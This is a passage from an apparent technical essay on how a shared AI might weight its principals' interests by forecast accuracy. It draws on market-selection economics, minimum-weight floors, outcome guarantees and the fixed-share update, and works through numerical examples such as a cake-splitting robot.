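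The best argument for protection is that the world can change. Suppose the true frequency is 0.6 for 1,000 days and then switches permanently to 0.4. Bob is right from then on, but he recovers at the same rate he lost, so he needs about another 1,000 days to catch up with Alice. For most of that time the AI relies on Alice's forecasts, which are now worse. Keeping some weight on Bob's forecasts would let the AI adjust to the change much sooner, which would benefit Alice too.

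The principals could all accept this argument at the start if they suspect that their models leave something out, so nobody has to overrule them. Economists call such models misspecified, and *Robust Social Planning* (2025) studies a planner who worries that the individuals she serves have misspecified models. If Alice and Bob had built the possible switch into their predictions, the ordinary Bayesian update would already account for it.

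The argument applies most directly to the weights used to pool forecasts. Alice can accept that Bob's predictions are useful again without agreeing to give back the priority he lost, because the switch on day 1,000 doesn't undo the bets she won before it. To protect his priority as well, they would have to agree beforehand that influence should follow recent accuracy instead of the whole record.

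## When do traders with inaccurate beliefs stay in the market?

According to the market selection hypothesis, traders who forecast well should win money from those who forecast badly, until the good forecasters own nearly everything and prices reflect their beliefs. Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that competition leaves only the firms that make profits, whatever reasoning led them there. Milton Friedman made a similar argument in 1953, and others extended the idea to investors in the 1960s. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, review the evidence and conclude that the hypothesis holds in some economies and fails in others.

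The failures are relevant to designing a shared AI because a trader's wealth and a principal's weight can follow the same rule. If some feature of a market keeps a poor forecaster from losing everything, a designer might be able to copy it.

### The conditions for ruin

Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, proved the hypothesis for traders who choose both what to buy and how much to save. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the proof to every Pareto-optimal allocation. Besides assuming that traders maximise expected utility added up over time, the result needs three conditions:

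- Markets are complete. For every possible event, traders can buy or sell a claim that pays only if it happens, and they can sell claims on all their future income.
- Everyone has the same discount factor, which is the value a person puts on utility in the next period relative to utility now.
- Total consumption in each period stays below some fixed limit.

Under these conditions, a trader's consumption tends to zero if their beliefs are persistently less accurate than another trader's. This holds whatever the traders' attitudes to risk, provided that marginal utility (the value of a little more consumption) rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.

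The proof starts from the same weighted sum as the theorem for a shared AI. In *The Market Organism* (2006), Blume and Easley note that a Pareto-optimal allocation maximises a weighted sum of the traders' expected utilities. If they share a discount factor, then after any sequence of events the product

starting weight × probability the trader gave to those events × the trader's marginal utility

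must be the same for everyone, since otherwise moving a little consumption from one trader to another would raise the sum. The first two factors are the ones that Critch and Russell multiply to get a principal's current priority. The odds between two traders' weights therefore change by exactly the same likelihood ratios as in the AI. Economists add an account of what a weight buys.

Suppose Alice and Bob trade on their daily yes-or-no forecasts of 0.6 and 0.4, and Alice is right. As the odds against Bob grow without limit, so must the ratio of his marginal utility to Alice's. Total consumption is limited, so her marginal utility can't fall below a certain level. His must therefore go to infinity, which means his consumption goes to zero.

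If Alice and Bob both have logarithmic utility, their shares of consumption equal their weights. If both are more risk-averse than that, Bob's share shrinks more slowly. Relative risk aversion is roughly the percentage by which marginal utility falls when consumption rises by 1%, and it equals 1 for logarithmic utility. After 100 days, Alice's weight is typically 3,300 times Bob's. With constant relative risk aversion of 5, she then consumes only about five times as much as Bob, but after 1,000 days she consumes about 11 million times as much.

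Bob accepts these terms because he expects to win, and Blume and Easley's 2007 review explains why he would stake everything. Bob is certain that the long-run frequency of "yes" will be 0.4, so he gives zero probability to every endless sequence in which it settles at 0.6. He willingly sells Alice everything he would own in those sequences in return for more in the ones where it settles at 0.4, which leaves him with nothing when the frequency settles at 0.6.

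A trader with inaccurate beliefs can stay in the market if he is patient enough. Blume and Easley give each trader a survival index, equal to the logarithm of his discount factor minus the divergence of his beliefs from the truth, and prove that anyone whose index is below the highest vanishes. Bob's divergence is 0.081. With one observation a year and annual discount factors of 0.98 for Bob and 0.90 for Alice, his index would be −0.101 and hers −0.105, so she would vanish. This is a fair trade, since Alice gets more in the early years. A patient principal of a shared AI could keep his influence over later decisions in the same way, but a designer can't make principals more patient.

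Even traders who learn from evidence can lose out. Among Bayesian traders whose prior allows for the truth, Blume and Easley find that those who consider fewer possibilities win. Suppose Bob starts by treating every frequency of "yes" from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and updates correctly. If 60% of observations are "yes", the odds against him are about 8 to 1 after 100 observations and 81 to 1 after 10,000. His forecasts are soon nearly as good as Alice's, but he never recovers what he lost while learning. In a shared AI, a principal can likewise lose most of his influence because he started out considering more possibilities than the others did.

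### Limits on what traders can bet

In a complete market, Bob can bet all his future wages today. If he expects to work for 40 years and loses the bet, he will spend those years working to pay Alice.

*Speculation and Financial Wealth Distribution under Belief Heterogeneity* (Cao, 2014) studies a market where traders can borrow only against an asset they own, and anyone whose bets go badly can hand over the asset and keep their wages. Cao proves that every trader's consumption then stays above a positive minimum, so traders stay in the market however inaccurate their beliefs are.

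The guaranteed minimum can be very small. If the lowest wage is e, the highest total output is E and the discount factor is β, the proof gives a minimum c that satisfies

U(c) = (U(e) − β × U(E)) / (1 − β).

With logarithmic utility, a lowest wage of 1 and a highest output of 2, a trader's guaranteed minimum consumption is 0.5 when the discount factor is 0.5, but only 0.002 when it is 0.9. The proof can't establish a higher minimum because an optimist may choose to consume very little now to buy more of the asset.

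A designer can copy this protection. Under Critch and Russell's theorem, a principal stakes all his future priority on every disagreement. The designer could instead give each principal a new allotment of influence every year, such as a tenth of the AI's computing time, and forbid anyone to bet an allotment before it arrives. Bob might lose this year's tenth, but he would still get next year's. The rule would have to bind him against his own wishes, because he expects to win and would gladly sell next year's allotment now. (Cao's traders may also abandon their debts and start trading again at once, which raises separate questions about contracts that any party may leave.)

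Restrictions on betting can protect traders with inaccurate beliefs, but they can also let those traders build up holdings and move prices. In Cao's numerical example, when traders can buy the asset but can't borrow against it, the over-optimistic ones gradually accumulate it and drive up its price. When they can borrow, they survive but lose most of their financial wealth. In the published version, Cao (2018) concludes that stricter limits on borrowing protect the optimists' wealth and make prices more volatile. This accumulation requires an asset that traders can hold. A shared AI that only gave out allotments would avoid the problem, but one that let principals save and trade them might not.

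A trader's mistaken beliefs also don't lose him money if no available contract pays out on the events he is wrong about. Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the chance of rain but disagree about whether it will come with lightning, and the only available contracts pay out on rain. Bob can be wrong about lightning forever without losing any money to Alice.

*Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets* (Coury and Sciubba, 2009) proves that a trader whose beliefs never converge to the truth can survive as well as one who knows the truth, if there are fewer independent assets than possible states tomorrow. Each asset's price gives one equation for the probabilities that a trader assigns to those states. Only one set of beliefs fits the trader's behaviour when there are as many independent assets as states, but when there are fewer, many sets fit the same prices and the same trades, including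 some that never converge to the truth.

Incomplete markets can even drive out traders with accurate beliefs. Blume and Easley describe a case where optimists push asset prices so high that well-informed traders sensibly spend now instead of saving, and their share of wealth dwindles. Cao cites a simulation by Cogley, Sargent and Tsyrennikov in which people can trade only a bond with a fixed payment, and those with wrong beliefs save more as a precaution and eventually drive out those with accurate ones.

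To copy a missing market, the principals could agree on a list of observations that can change the weights. If the cake's colour is not on the list, a robot with equal weights splits every cake. Alice and Bob then give up the bet they both wanted, although Blume and colleagues' welfare argument for restricting trade may support this. If the principals disagree persistently about anything on the list, the weaker forecaster still loses his weight, though more slowly. With half of the daily yes-or-no observations excluded, Bob's weight would take 200 days to fall as far as it otherwise would in 100.

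### Preferences and growth

Traders with inaccurate beliefs can also survive because of their preferences. In the standard model with constant relative risk aversion, one number sets both how much a person dislikes risk and how reluctant they are to shift consumption between periods. Epstein-Zin preferences use a separate number for each. Dindo (2019), in *Survival in Speculative Markets*, shows that the market selection hypothesis can fail under these preferences even if markets are complete.

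Dindo represents each trader as a trader with logarithmic utility who would make the same choices. This imagined trader has "effective beliefs", which describe how the real trader bets, and an effective discount factor, which describes how he saves. Someone who is more cautious than a logarithmic trader invests as if he were more pessimistic than he is. If he is also too optimistic, his caution and optimism can offset each other. His investments may then grow faster than those of an equally cautious trader with correct beliefs, and he can end up with all the wealth. If he is even more optimistic, both traders may survive, because each does better when the other's beliefs dominate prices. Jaroslav Borovička had already used a different method to find cases where traders with inaccurate beliefs survive. If all traders have the same standard preferences, however, the effect on saving cancels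 the effect on betting, and the accurate trader ends up with all the wealth.

A designer can't use this, because the principals' preferences aren't the designer's to choose. An AI that treated Bob as more cautious than he is would be serving preferences he doesn't have. Critch and Russell's theorem also assumes expected utility, so it doesn't specify how weights should move for principals with Epstein-Zin preferences.

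Poor forecasters can also survive because of growth. *Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) shows that such traders vanish if either total consumption or relative risk aversion is bounded, but may survive if neither is. As a trader's record worsens, his marginal utility must keep rising relative to the others', but if people are very risk-averse, a small difference in consumption is enough to make a huge difference in marginal utility.

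For example, suppose each extra unit that Alice or Bob consumes divides that person's marginal utility by e (about 2.7). The difference between their consumption then equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their weights. After 1,000 days, Alice's weight is typically about 10^35 times Bob's, so she should get about 81 more units than he does. Bob still gets almost half if there are a million units to share, but almost nothing if there are only 50.

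A designer can't build this kind of growth into an AI by choosing an update rule, and can't control the curvature of Bob's utility. But the example shows that we can't tell from the collapse of a principal's weight how badly that principal will fare. A principal whose wants are nearly satisfied may hardly notice, while one who can always use twice as much would lose nearly everything.

### Luck and wrong models

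The results so far concern a limited number of traders. Massari (2019), in *Market selection in large economies*, finds that luck can determine which traders survive when there is a continuum of traders, each with a different belief.

Massari's main example uses an urn that starts with one red ball and one white ball. In each period someone draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour. One group of traders sees what is in the urn before every draw, so they always know the correct odds. Each trader in the other group has a fixed opinion about the chance of red, and these opinions cover every value between 0 and 1.

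All the fixed opinions are wrong, because the odds change with every draw. But the share of red balls eventually settles near a value that differs from run to run, and some trader in the second group has believed in that value all along. As a group, these traders do as well as if they had known the odds. If their relative risk aversion is below 1, they also save more, because each expects high returns in the runs he considers likely. The informed traders then vanish. With risk aversion of 0.5, their consumption relative to the other group's shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of draws. Prices still become accurate, because wealth passes to the traders whose opinions happen to fit.

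With finitely many traders, the probability of such lasting luck is zero, so it is not a concern for an AI shared by a few companies or states. In a large group, some inaccurate principals could be lucky for a while. If 1,000 of them each start with the same influence as an accurate principal, each has at most a 1% chance of ever having 100 times his influence, so on average up to ten might do so. A design wouldn't be worth basing on this luck, because it doesn't protect any particular principal.

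In practice, every principal may have a wrong model of the world. Selection then favours whoever is closest to the truth, which can be worse than keeping everyone. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* points out that choosing the most accurate trader loses the accuracy gained when opposite biases cancel. If the true frequency of "yes" is 0.52, Alice's forecast of 0.6 is better than Bob's 0.4, so she eventually gains almost all the influence. Her forecast has a divergence of 0.013 from the truth, while an even mix of the two would predict 0.5, with a divergence of only 0.0008.

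Bottazzi, Giachini and Ottaviani (2023), in *Market selection and learning under model misspecification*, compare traders who each weigh several wrong models, to see which ways of learning survive in this situation. A Bayesian trader eventually does about as well as the best single model. An under-reacting trader moves only part of the way towards the Bayesian answer after each observation, so he can keep mixing the models. Another trader starts afresh every period, remembering only the latest observation.

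If the observations are independent and the truth is a mixture of the models, a trader who under-reacts enough drives out the one with the short memory. If each observation instead depends on the one before, the trader with the short memory can do better by responding to recent changes that averaging smooths away. Bottazzi and colleagues find no general ranking. The rules that survive in every case rely on information about all the other traders in the market.

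The rule that updates a shared AI's weights is a way of learning, so designers can choose how the AI learns, whereas they can't build in preferences or luck. A rule that under-reacts to new evidence would help the AI keep mixing forecasts from principals with opposite biases. But Bottazzi and colleagues' results don't guarantee that it would do better than the Bayesian rule or a rule with a short memory without some knowledge of how the principals are wrong.

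### Surviving without having any effect

Survival in these models means continuing to consume, and a trader can do that without affecting prices. In some of Coury and Sciubba's markets, prices would stay the same if a surviving trader with wrong beliefs learned the truth, because he already trades as if he knew it. They also construct a two-trader market in which the less patient trader has wrong beliefs yet survives, and prices would change if she learned the truth.

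Conversely, Bob can continue to influence prices while his share of consumption goes to zero. Kogan and colleagues show that a trader's effect on prices depends on how much his share fluctuates, not on how large it is. Prices reflect how badly people will want more consumption in different circumstances. If Bob's small share fluctuates, so does what is left for Alice, and if her risk aversion grows without limit, even tiny fluctuations can matter to her and so affect prices.

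A principal's weight can likewise be positive and have no effect. In the cake example, the robot splits a red cake only if Bob's weight is at least a third. A minimum weight of 0.3 would keep his weight from vanishing but would never get him any red cake. The economists' models rule this out by assuming that consumption is finely divisible and that the first small amount is immensely valuable, so every positive weight gets its holder some consumption.

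A tiny weight can also decide the outcome when its owner has a lot at stake. Suppose Bob's weight is 0.001 and he expects to lose 10,000 units from a project, while Alice expects to gain 5. The AI counts his loss as 10 and her gain as just under 5, so it drops the project. The principals could check whether Bob's weight matters by having the AI plan once with his current weight and once with a weight of zero, then comparing the decisions.

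## What does a minimum weight protect, and what does it cost?

The simplest way to stop a weight from vanishing is to set a minimum, or floor. After each observation, the AI updates the weights by Bayes' rule, raises any weight below the floor to the floor, and shrinks the others proportionally so that the weights sum to one. With a floor of 0.1, weights of 0.95 and 0.05 become 0.9 and 0.1.

With three or more principals, the shrinking can push another weight under the floor, so the AI may have to repeat the last two steps. Weights of 0.85, 0.105 and 0.045 first become about 0.801, 0.099 and 0.1, and then 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, study floors of this kind for pooling forecasts, and prove a limit on the lost accuracy close to the one for the fixed-share update, which gives every forecaster a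 little weight at each step.)

### Where the next update starts

The designer has to decide whether the next update starts from the raised weights or the original ones. Suppose Alice forecasts 0.6 each day and Bob forecasts 0.4, Alice is right, and the floor is 0.1. Bob's weight typically reaches the floor after about 27 days. If the AI carries the raised weights forward, the odds against him never exceed 9 to 1, and a single "no" outcome cuts them to 6 to 1. His weight therefore repeatedly rises back above the floor. In the long run, it is at 0.1 on only about a third of days and averages about 0.23.

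The AI could instead keep the plain Bayesian weights as a separate record and apply the floor only when it chooses an action. Bob's weight then soon reaches 0.1 and stays there, because a few "no" observations make little difference to odds of thousands to one.

The choice matters most when the world changes. If the true frequency switches to 0.4 after 1,000 days, Bob typically catches up with Alice within a month if the AI carries the raised weights forward, but he needs about another 1,000 days if it keeps a separate record. Carrying the weights forward also helps a principal who called something impossible that then happened, since he can build his weight up again from the floor. But if nothing changes, carrying the weights forward means Alice's weight averages about 0.77 instead of settling at 0.9.

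### Why a binding floor departs from the optimal rule

A minimum weight binds when it changes a principal's weight. Under Critch and Russell's theorem, a policy is ex ante Pareto optimal only if the same pair of starting weights accounts for what the AI does after every possible observation.

In the cake example, a red cake multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by nine, and a green cake divides it by nine. The ratio after red is therefore 81 times the ratio after green, whatever the starting weights. With equal starting weights, the ratios are 9 to 1 and 1 to 9. A floor of 0.2 changes them to 4 to 1 and 1 to 4, which differ by a factor of only 16, so no starting weights could produce both without the floor. If the robot could divide the cake however finely it needed to, Alice and Bob would both expect to gain if it gave her a little more of a red cake and him a little more of a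 green one.

If the robot can't make such small adjustments, a floor may change the weights without changing any action. The policy is then still Pareto optimal, but the floor doesn't protect anyone.

### A cake that the robot can only halve

The original robot can only split the cake in half or give it all to one person. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the floor f is at least 0.1, so it determines Bob's weight after a red cake. Giving Alice everything scores 30 × (1 − f) and splitting scores 20, so the two are equal when f is 1/3.

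A floor of 0.3 therefore gets Bob nothing, while at 0.34 the robot splits every cake and each principal's expected utility falls from 27 to 20. No floor produces an intermediate outcome, except for the tie at exactly 1/3.

If half a cake is worth h to each of them and a whole cake is worth 30, the robot splits a red cake once the floor exceeds 1 − h/30. With h at 25, the threshold is 1/6, and the split lowers what each of them expects in advance by 2 units. With h at 16, the threshold is about 0.47 and the loss is 11 units. A principal who negotiates a floor therefore can't tell from its size alone what he will get.

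A floor is also weak protection against large losses. Suppose Alice would gain 1,000 units from a project and Bob would lose 100. With two principals, the floor can't be higher than one half, and even at one half the AI counts 500 units for the project and 50 against it. Bob would need a weight above 10/11 to stop it.

### A cake that the robot can divide finely

Now suppose the robot can cut the cake into shares of any size, and each principal's utility is the natural logarithm of their share. The robot maximises

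(Alice's weight) × ln(Alice's share) + (Bob's weight) × ln(Bob's share).

Giving Alice slightly more raises the first term at a rate equal to her weight divided by her share, and lowers the second at a rate equal to Bob's weight divided by his share. The best division makes these rates equal. Since the shares and the weights both sum to one, each principal's share must equal their weight, so a principal whose weight increases gets more cake.

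Alice still gives red a probability of 0.9 and Bob gives it 0.1. Without a floor, whoever guessed the colour better gets 0.9 of the cake. With a floor of 0.2, the winner gets 0.8 and the loser's share doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. Before seeing the cake, each of them expects a log share of

- 0.9 × ln(0.9) + 0.1 × ln(0.1) ≈ −0.325 without the floor
- 0.9 × ln(0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2) ≈ −0.362 with the floor.

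The floor costs each of them 0.037 nats, which is as bad as losing 3.6% of their share whatever the cake's colour. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.037.

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of an 80/20 forecast from a 90/10 truth. The floor gives Alice the shares she would have received if she had believed 80/20 and Bob had believed 20/80. Her expected loss from the floor is therefore the same as her expected loss from betting on a forecast less confident than her own.

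A similar result holds for any number of principals with logarithmic utility. The sum of their expected losses, each multiplied by that principal's starting weight, equals the average divergence of the floored weights from the Bayesian ones, where the average uses the pooled forecast's probability for each observation. This follows because a principal's starting weight times the probability he gave to an observation equals his updated weight times the pooled probability. The divergence is positive whenever the two sets of weights differ, so a binding floor always causes a loss by this measure.

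The table compares the two kinds of cake when Alice and Bob start with equal weights.

| Floor | Loser's share, finely divided | Cost to each, in nats | Same as losing this much of one's share | Loser's share, halves only | Cost to each, in units of utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0% | None | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.037 | 3.6% | None | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.116 | 11% | None | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.226 | 20% | Half | 7 |
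| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.368 | 31% | Half | 7 |

When the robot can divide the cake finely, the principals lose almost nothing by adding a little protection. A floor of 0.11 gives the loser a tenth more cake than he would otherwise get, and each principal loses only about 0.0005 nats. The loss grows slowly at first because the Bayesian weights are optimal by the principals' own beliefs, and small departures from an optimum do little damage.

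### Who gains from a floor?

Alice and Bob lose equally from the floor because they start with equal weights. Suppose instead that Alice starts with 0.8, Bob starts with 0.2, and the floor is 0.2. Without the floor, Bob's weight would fall to 0.03 after a red cake. After a green cake it rises to 0.69, so the floor has no effect. Given their own beliefs, Bob expects to gain 0.20 nats from the floor and Alice expects to lose 0.18, so Bob has a reason to ask for it even if he is sure of his forecast.

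A floor is an inefficient way to help Bob, though. Starting weights of 0.6 and 0.4 with no floor would be better for both, by about 0.06 nats for Alice and 0.09 for Bob. A principal who trusts his own forecast should therefore bargain for a higher starting weight. A floor makes more sense for someone who suspects his forecast is wrong, or who answers to people who never agreed to bet on it.

### Guaranteeing outcomes

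An outcome guarantee sets a minimum on what a principal receives. The AI keeps the Bayesian weights but chooses only among policies that meet the guarantee. If utility is logarithmic, guaranteeing a principal a fifth of the finely divided cake has the same effect as a minimum weight of 0.2.

For other utilities the two can differ a lot. If both principals have a relative risk aversion of 2, a weight of 0.1 already gives the loser a quarter of the cake. The guarantee of a fifth would then change nothing, while a floor of 0.2 would give him a third. If their relative risk aversion is 0.5, a weight of 0.1 gives him only about 1%, and a floor of 0.2 raises that to only 6%.

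When the robot can divide the cake only in half, a guarantee can also produce the compromises that a floor misses. Suppose the robot can randomise and guarantees each principal an expected utility of at least 5 after it has seen the colour. If the cake is red, it splits the cake with probability 1/4 and otherwise gives it all to Alice. Bob then expects 5 units, and Alice expects 27.5. Before the colour is known, each expects 0.9 × 27.5 + 0.1 × 5 = 25.25, which is 1.75 less than under the full bet. In effect, the guarantee raises Bob's weight to 1/3, where the two actions score equally, and then determines how often the robot takes each.

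The extra flexibility could keep Alice and Bob in the deal. If each could get 23 units alone, any floor high enough to change the division would make them unwilling to share a robot, but they would still want to share one that guaranteed each of them an average of up to about 11.4 units. Because the guarantee covers only the average, the loser would still get no cake three times in seven at 11.4 units.

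The AI could reserve resources for each principal, such as a yearly allotment of computing time that nobody may bet in advance. Everyone can check whether it has done so, even if they disagree about probabilities. But Bob's allotment is wasted whenever he has nothing to run, unless he may sell the unused part of the current year's allotment.

**Minimum expected utility.** A guarantee of expected utility lets the AI choose whichever way of providing it takes the least from the other principals, but the principals have to agree whose beliefs to use. Suppose a new cake arrives every day, and the AI guarantees that Bob will expect at least 20 units from it by his own beliefs. If he continues to think that each cake has a 90% chance of being green, the AI can promise him the whole cake when it is green and nothing when it is red. He expects 27 units, which meets the guarantee. Alice thinks the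 chance of green is 10%, so by her beliefs the promise is worth only 3 units. If she is right, Bob gets no cake nine days out of ten, even though the AI still meets its guarantee. A guarantee measured by a principal's own beliefs therefore does little for someone who forecasts poorly.

Using Alice's beliefs would prevent this, but the AI might then provide things Bob considers useless. The pooled forecast is a compromise, and it becomes more accurate as evidence accumulates. The strictest version requires the guarantee to hold under every principal's beliefs. This rules out empty promises, but a guarantee of 20 units then forces an equal split.

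**Vetoes over named actions.** A veto would let Bob stop the project that leaves him 100 units worse off, however low his weight had fallen. If the principals forbid an action from the start, Critch and Russell's theorem still applies to the remaining actions. Their model doesn't cover a veto that Bob can use or waive later, and he could use such a veto to demand a large payment for allowing a project that barely affects him. That is a reason to limit vetoes to a short list of serious harms. Vetoes also only block actions, so an AI could respect all of them and still do nothing to help Bob.

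### Efficient contracts that lead to misery

Some efficient contracts drive people towards misery even when nobody disagrees about probabilities. *On Efficient Distribution With Private Information* (Atkeson and Lucas, 1992) studies an economy with many consumers whose needs change in ways only they can observe. A planner would like to give more to whoever currently needs more, but then everyone would claim to be in need. The planner therefore makes people who take more today accept less in the future. In the paper's examples, the efficient plan gives a growing share of the resources to a shrinking fraction of people.

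This process is called immiseration. *Efficient dynamic allocations in endowment economies with linear utilities and private information* (Olszewski and Safronov, 2020) describes the earlier result as showing that, for some strictly concave utility functions, almost everyone's wealth must become arbitrarily small while a vanishing fraction of people become infinitely rich. The paper also shows that some efficient allocations have this pattern when utility is linear.

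Atkeson and Lucas (1993), in *Efficiency and Equality in a Simple Model of Efficient Unemployment Insurance*, show how a lower bound stops the process. In each period, a worker in their model either finds a job opportunity or doesn't, and nobody else can observe which. Full insurance would give workers no reason to work. The efficient contract therefore adjusts each worker's entitlement, meaning his expected discounted utility from then on, according to his employment history. If workers could trade away all their future claims, almost all of them would end up with nothing. Atkeson and Lucas instead require every entitlement to stay above a minimum.

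When a worker at the minimum finds a job, he in effect saves part of his earnings, so his entitlement rises again. The minimum is therefore a reflecting barrier, like a floor on the weights when the AI carries the raised weights forward. The distribution of entitlements across the population becomes stable, with some people at the minimum, while individual families still rise and fall with their luck.

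Stricter limits reduce long-run inequality, but they lower welfare as judged at the start because they leave less room to insure workers. Atkeson and Lucas acknowledge that efficiency doesn't require the minimum. They justify it by assuming that people have only limited rights to sell what their heirs will consume.

*Opportunity and Social Mobility* (Phelan, 2006) gives future generations direct weight instead of imposing a minimum. In its model, each person lives for one period and cares about his child, and the planner can't observe how hard anyone works. A plan that is best for the first generation makes inequality grow forever, so average utility keeps falling. Phelan ranks plans as someone would who didn't know which generation he would be born into, which amounts to counting all generations equally. By that standard, the plan with ever-growing inequality is the worst possible.

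The best plan by Phelan's standard still makes some children poorer than others, even though equal opportunity is feasible. When children start out equal, letting a child's consumption depend slightly on the parent's output does almost no harm and gives the parent a reason to work. But the effect fades, and the expected consumption of a poor family's descendants eventually returns to the average.

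This kind of remedy can work without weighting all generations equally. Farhi and Werning's *Inequality and social discounting* (2007) studies plans that place a "positive but vanishing weight" on the welfare of future generations. According to Phelan, an earlier version of the work showed that inequality stays finite if society gives future generations more weight than the first generation's altruism does.

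In these models, people become poor because of incentives rather than bad forecasts. A worker's entitlement falls after a run of bad luck, which helps keep workers honest about their job opportunities. Bob's weight, by contrast, falls because he has lost bets about the world. The economic results therefore don't show how much a shared AI would lose by having a floor, or whether a floor would make principals less careful about their forecasts. They do show that judging a contract only at the start can justify ruining almost everyone, even when everyone's beliefs are accurate.

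The designer of a shared AI whose principals are states could borrow the idea of counting later citizens directly. Suppose the AI's objective discounts each state's utility by 5% a year, and Alice's state has won nearly all the weight. The designer adds a separate term for each state's citizens, with a weight of 0.1 on a scale where the original weights total 1. These terms are discounted by only 3% a year, so their relative importance grows over time. The total weight of Bob's state would be about 12% after 20 years and 31% after a century. The AI must not multiply the added weights by the probability that each state gave to the evidence, or they would collapse too. It could evaluate the new terms with the pooled forecast.

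### How high, and for how many?

One way to set a floor is to decide what outcome a principal needs, then calculate the weight that would secure it. If the robot can divide the cake only in half, a principal needs a floor of just over 1/3 to secure half the cake, and no floor can secure a smaller piece. This method requires a good idea of the choices the AI will face. If those are unknown, an outcome guarantee is safer.

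The floor can also be chosen by how much Alice and Bob would give up to protect the loser. If each would accept the equivalent of a 5% smaller share, the floor for the single, finely divided cake is about 0.22. When an AI runs for years, however, each of them expects to win nearly all the weight. With a separate Bayesian record, a floor of 0.22 would then take 22% of every later cake from the eventual winner.

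The number of principals also limits the floor. With n principals, the floor f can't exceed 1/n, and no principal's weight can exceed 1 − (n − 1) × f. If f is 0.05, the best forecaster can have a weight of up to 0.95 with two principals and 0.55 with ten. With 20 principals, the AI is back to fixed weights, all equal to 0.05.

The principals could instead agree on the total weight to protect and divide it equally. If they protect 0.2, the best forecaster's weight can always reach at least 0.8, however many principals there are. But with 190 states, each state's floor is only about 0.001. A floor this small still gets a state something when the AI can divide resources finely. When the AI must choose between a few large projects, the floor will rarely matter unless many states want the same thing. A hundred states at the floor would together have about a tenth of the weight.

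Equal floors also reward principals for splitting up, since a company could register ten subsidiaries and collect ten floors. Setting each floor at a fixed fraction of the principal's starting weight removes this advantage, as long as the subsidiaries have to share the company's original weight. The principals with the smallest starting weights then get the least protection, so a designer who wants to raise their floors needs rules about who counts as a separate principal.

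## How does the fixed-share update keep every weight above zero?

After every observation, the fixed-share update takes a small fraction of all the weight and divides it equally among the principals, whereas a floor acts only when a weight falls below it. The update comes from prediction with expert advice, a branch of machine learning. In each round, a forecaster collects a probability from each of several experts, combines them into one forecast and then sees what happens. The theory makes no assumptions about what produces the observations, so its guarantees hold for every possible sequence.

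The usual aim is to do nearly as well as the single best expert. Standard methods, which amount to Bayes' rule under log loss, achieve this easily. Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016) state that these methods' regret against the best of N experts is at most ln N, however long the run.

But there may be no single expert who predicts well throughout. In *Tracking the Best Expert*, Herbster and Warmuth (1998) studied a harder problem, in which the forecaster is compared with someone who uses hindsight to divide the observations into segments and pick the best expert for each. They asked how close the forecaster can come without knowing where the segments begin and end.

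The Bayesian update can do badly by this standard. If the true frequency of "yes" changes from 0.6 to 0.4 after 1,000 days, Bob needs about another 1,000 days to catch up with Alice. Over all 2,000 days, the Bayesian pool typically loses about 81 nats more than it would by following Alice and then Bob.

### The update

With d principals and a sharing rate a between 0 and 1, the AI takes two steps after each observation:

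1. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Call a principal's weight after this step v.
2. It sets his new weight to a/d + (1 − a) × v.

Every principal gives up the same fraction, a, of their weight and gets back an equal share of what the AI collects. Suppose a is 0.02 and Alice and Bob each start with a weight of 0.5. A "yes" lowers Bob's weight to 0.4, and sharing then raises it to 0.402.

No weight can end a day below a/d, which is 0.01 here, because even a principal with a v of zero receives that much. In the frozen-lake test, one principal's weight fell to zero for good when the agent slipped, because he had called slipping impossible. Under fixed share, he would have had some weight again before the agent's next move. The update also caps the largest weight at 1 − a + a/d, or 0.99.

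Herbster and Warmuth's original version differs slightly because each expert shares only with the other experts and gets none of his own contribution back. Lu and Zhang (2019) give its formula in *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert*. Robinson and Herbster (2021) note in *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory* that the two versions are equivalent once the rate is rescaled. With two principals, a rate of 0.01 in the original is equivalent to 0.02 here. A contract that specifies a rate should therefore specify the version too, since at 0.02 the original would give Bob a floor of 0.02.

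The AI can divide the shared weight in proportion to the starting weights instead of equally. Each principal's floor is then *a* times his starting weight, which again removes the advantage of registering subsidiaries.

### A coin that may be flipped again

In their proof, Critch and Russell imagined a hidden coin, flipped once before the AI begins, that determines whose beliefs are true. Bayes' rule gives the fixed-share update if someone may flip the coin again after every observation.

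*Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (Koolen and de Rooij, 2013) describes this update as a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes at random and we see only its effects. Here the state is the name of the principal whose forecasts are currently right. After each observation, it stays the same with probability 1 − a. Otherwise a random draw picks the next name, and each of the d principals, including the current one, has a 1/d chance. Bob will be right tomorrow if he is right today and there is no draw, which has probability (1 − a) × v, or if a draw picks him, which has probability a/d. His new weight is the sum of these two probabilities.

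If the rate is 0, there is never a draw, so fixed share becomes the ordinary Bayesian update. If the rate is 1, there is a draw every day, so past records don't matter and the weights stay equal.

Koolen and de Rooij use the model only to construct forecasts, which they judge against whatever actually happens, so nobody has to believe that the draws are real.

### The regret bound

Choose any principal to follow on each of T days, switching from one to another k times. The log loss of the fixed-share pool exceeds the loss of following that sequence by at most

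ln d + k × ln(d/a) + (T − 1 − k) × ln(1/(1 − a)).

The pool's extra loss is the sum of ln d for the initial uncertainty about who is right, ln(d/a) for each switch, and ln(1/(1 − a)) for each later day without a switch.

The proof uses the model with random draws, which gives every possible sequence of principals some probability. The pool's probability for the whole run of observations is an average over these sequences, so it is at least the chosen sequence's contribution. That contribution is the probability the chosen principals gave to the observations, multiplied by the model's probability for the sequence. The model gives the first principal a probability of 1/d, each switch a/d and each day without a switch at least 1 − a. Multiplying these and taking minus the logarithm gives the bound.

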